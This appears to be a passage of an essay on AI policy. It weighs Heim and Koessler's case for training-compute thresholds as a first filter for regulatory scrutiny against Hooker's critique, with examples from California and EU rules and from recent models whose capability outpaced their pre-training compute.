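Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy, but think Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. They defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, not as a measure of how able or dangerous a model is. They compare it to the first stage of an ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials investigate further only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. In their view, a crude measure is acceptable as long as crossing the threshold triggers fairly light duties such as notification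 and testing, and regulators should use the test results to decide on heavier ones. The EU's rules partly follow this pattern, because a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

Compute has several advantages as a filter. It is known before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. Developers also can't easily get under the threshold by training with less compute, because with a given method that makes a worse model.

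This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, but a weaker answer to Hooker's worry that some small ones may be dangerous. The developer and the regulator lose some time if a filter selects a harmless model, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, California's definition of a frontier model excludes most of them, even though some advanced the frontier of capability. The definition includes Grok-3, if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is right, although Grok-3 scores well below the 2026 Claude models on the index. A company that has also trained a larger model still has duties under the law, but the smaller models do not create those duties.

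Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Their paper describes the situation in July 2024, two months before the first reasoning models. Since then, OpenAI's o3 has improved on GPT-4o by about twice as much as GPT-4.5 did on Epoch AI's index, even though GPT-4.5 had a much larger pre-training run. Part of o3's lead comes from using more compute for each answer, but a regulator who looked only at pre-training would have expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable.

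They recommend leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold ten times lower to allow for better post-training. They also discuss adding other criteria, such as test results for the most capable models and the number of users for the most widely used. But test results come later than compute figures, and the number of users isn't known until after release. Lowering the compute threshold is simpler but affects more developers. By their optimistic estimate, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and the amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.
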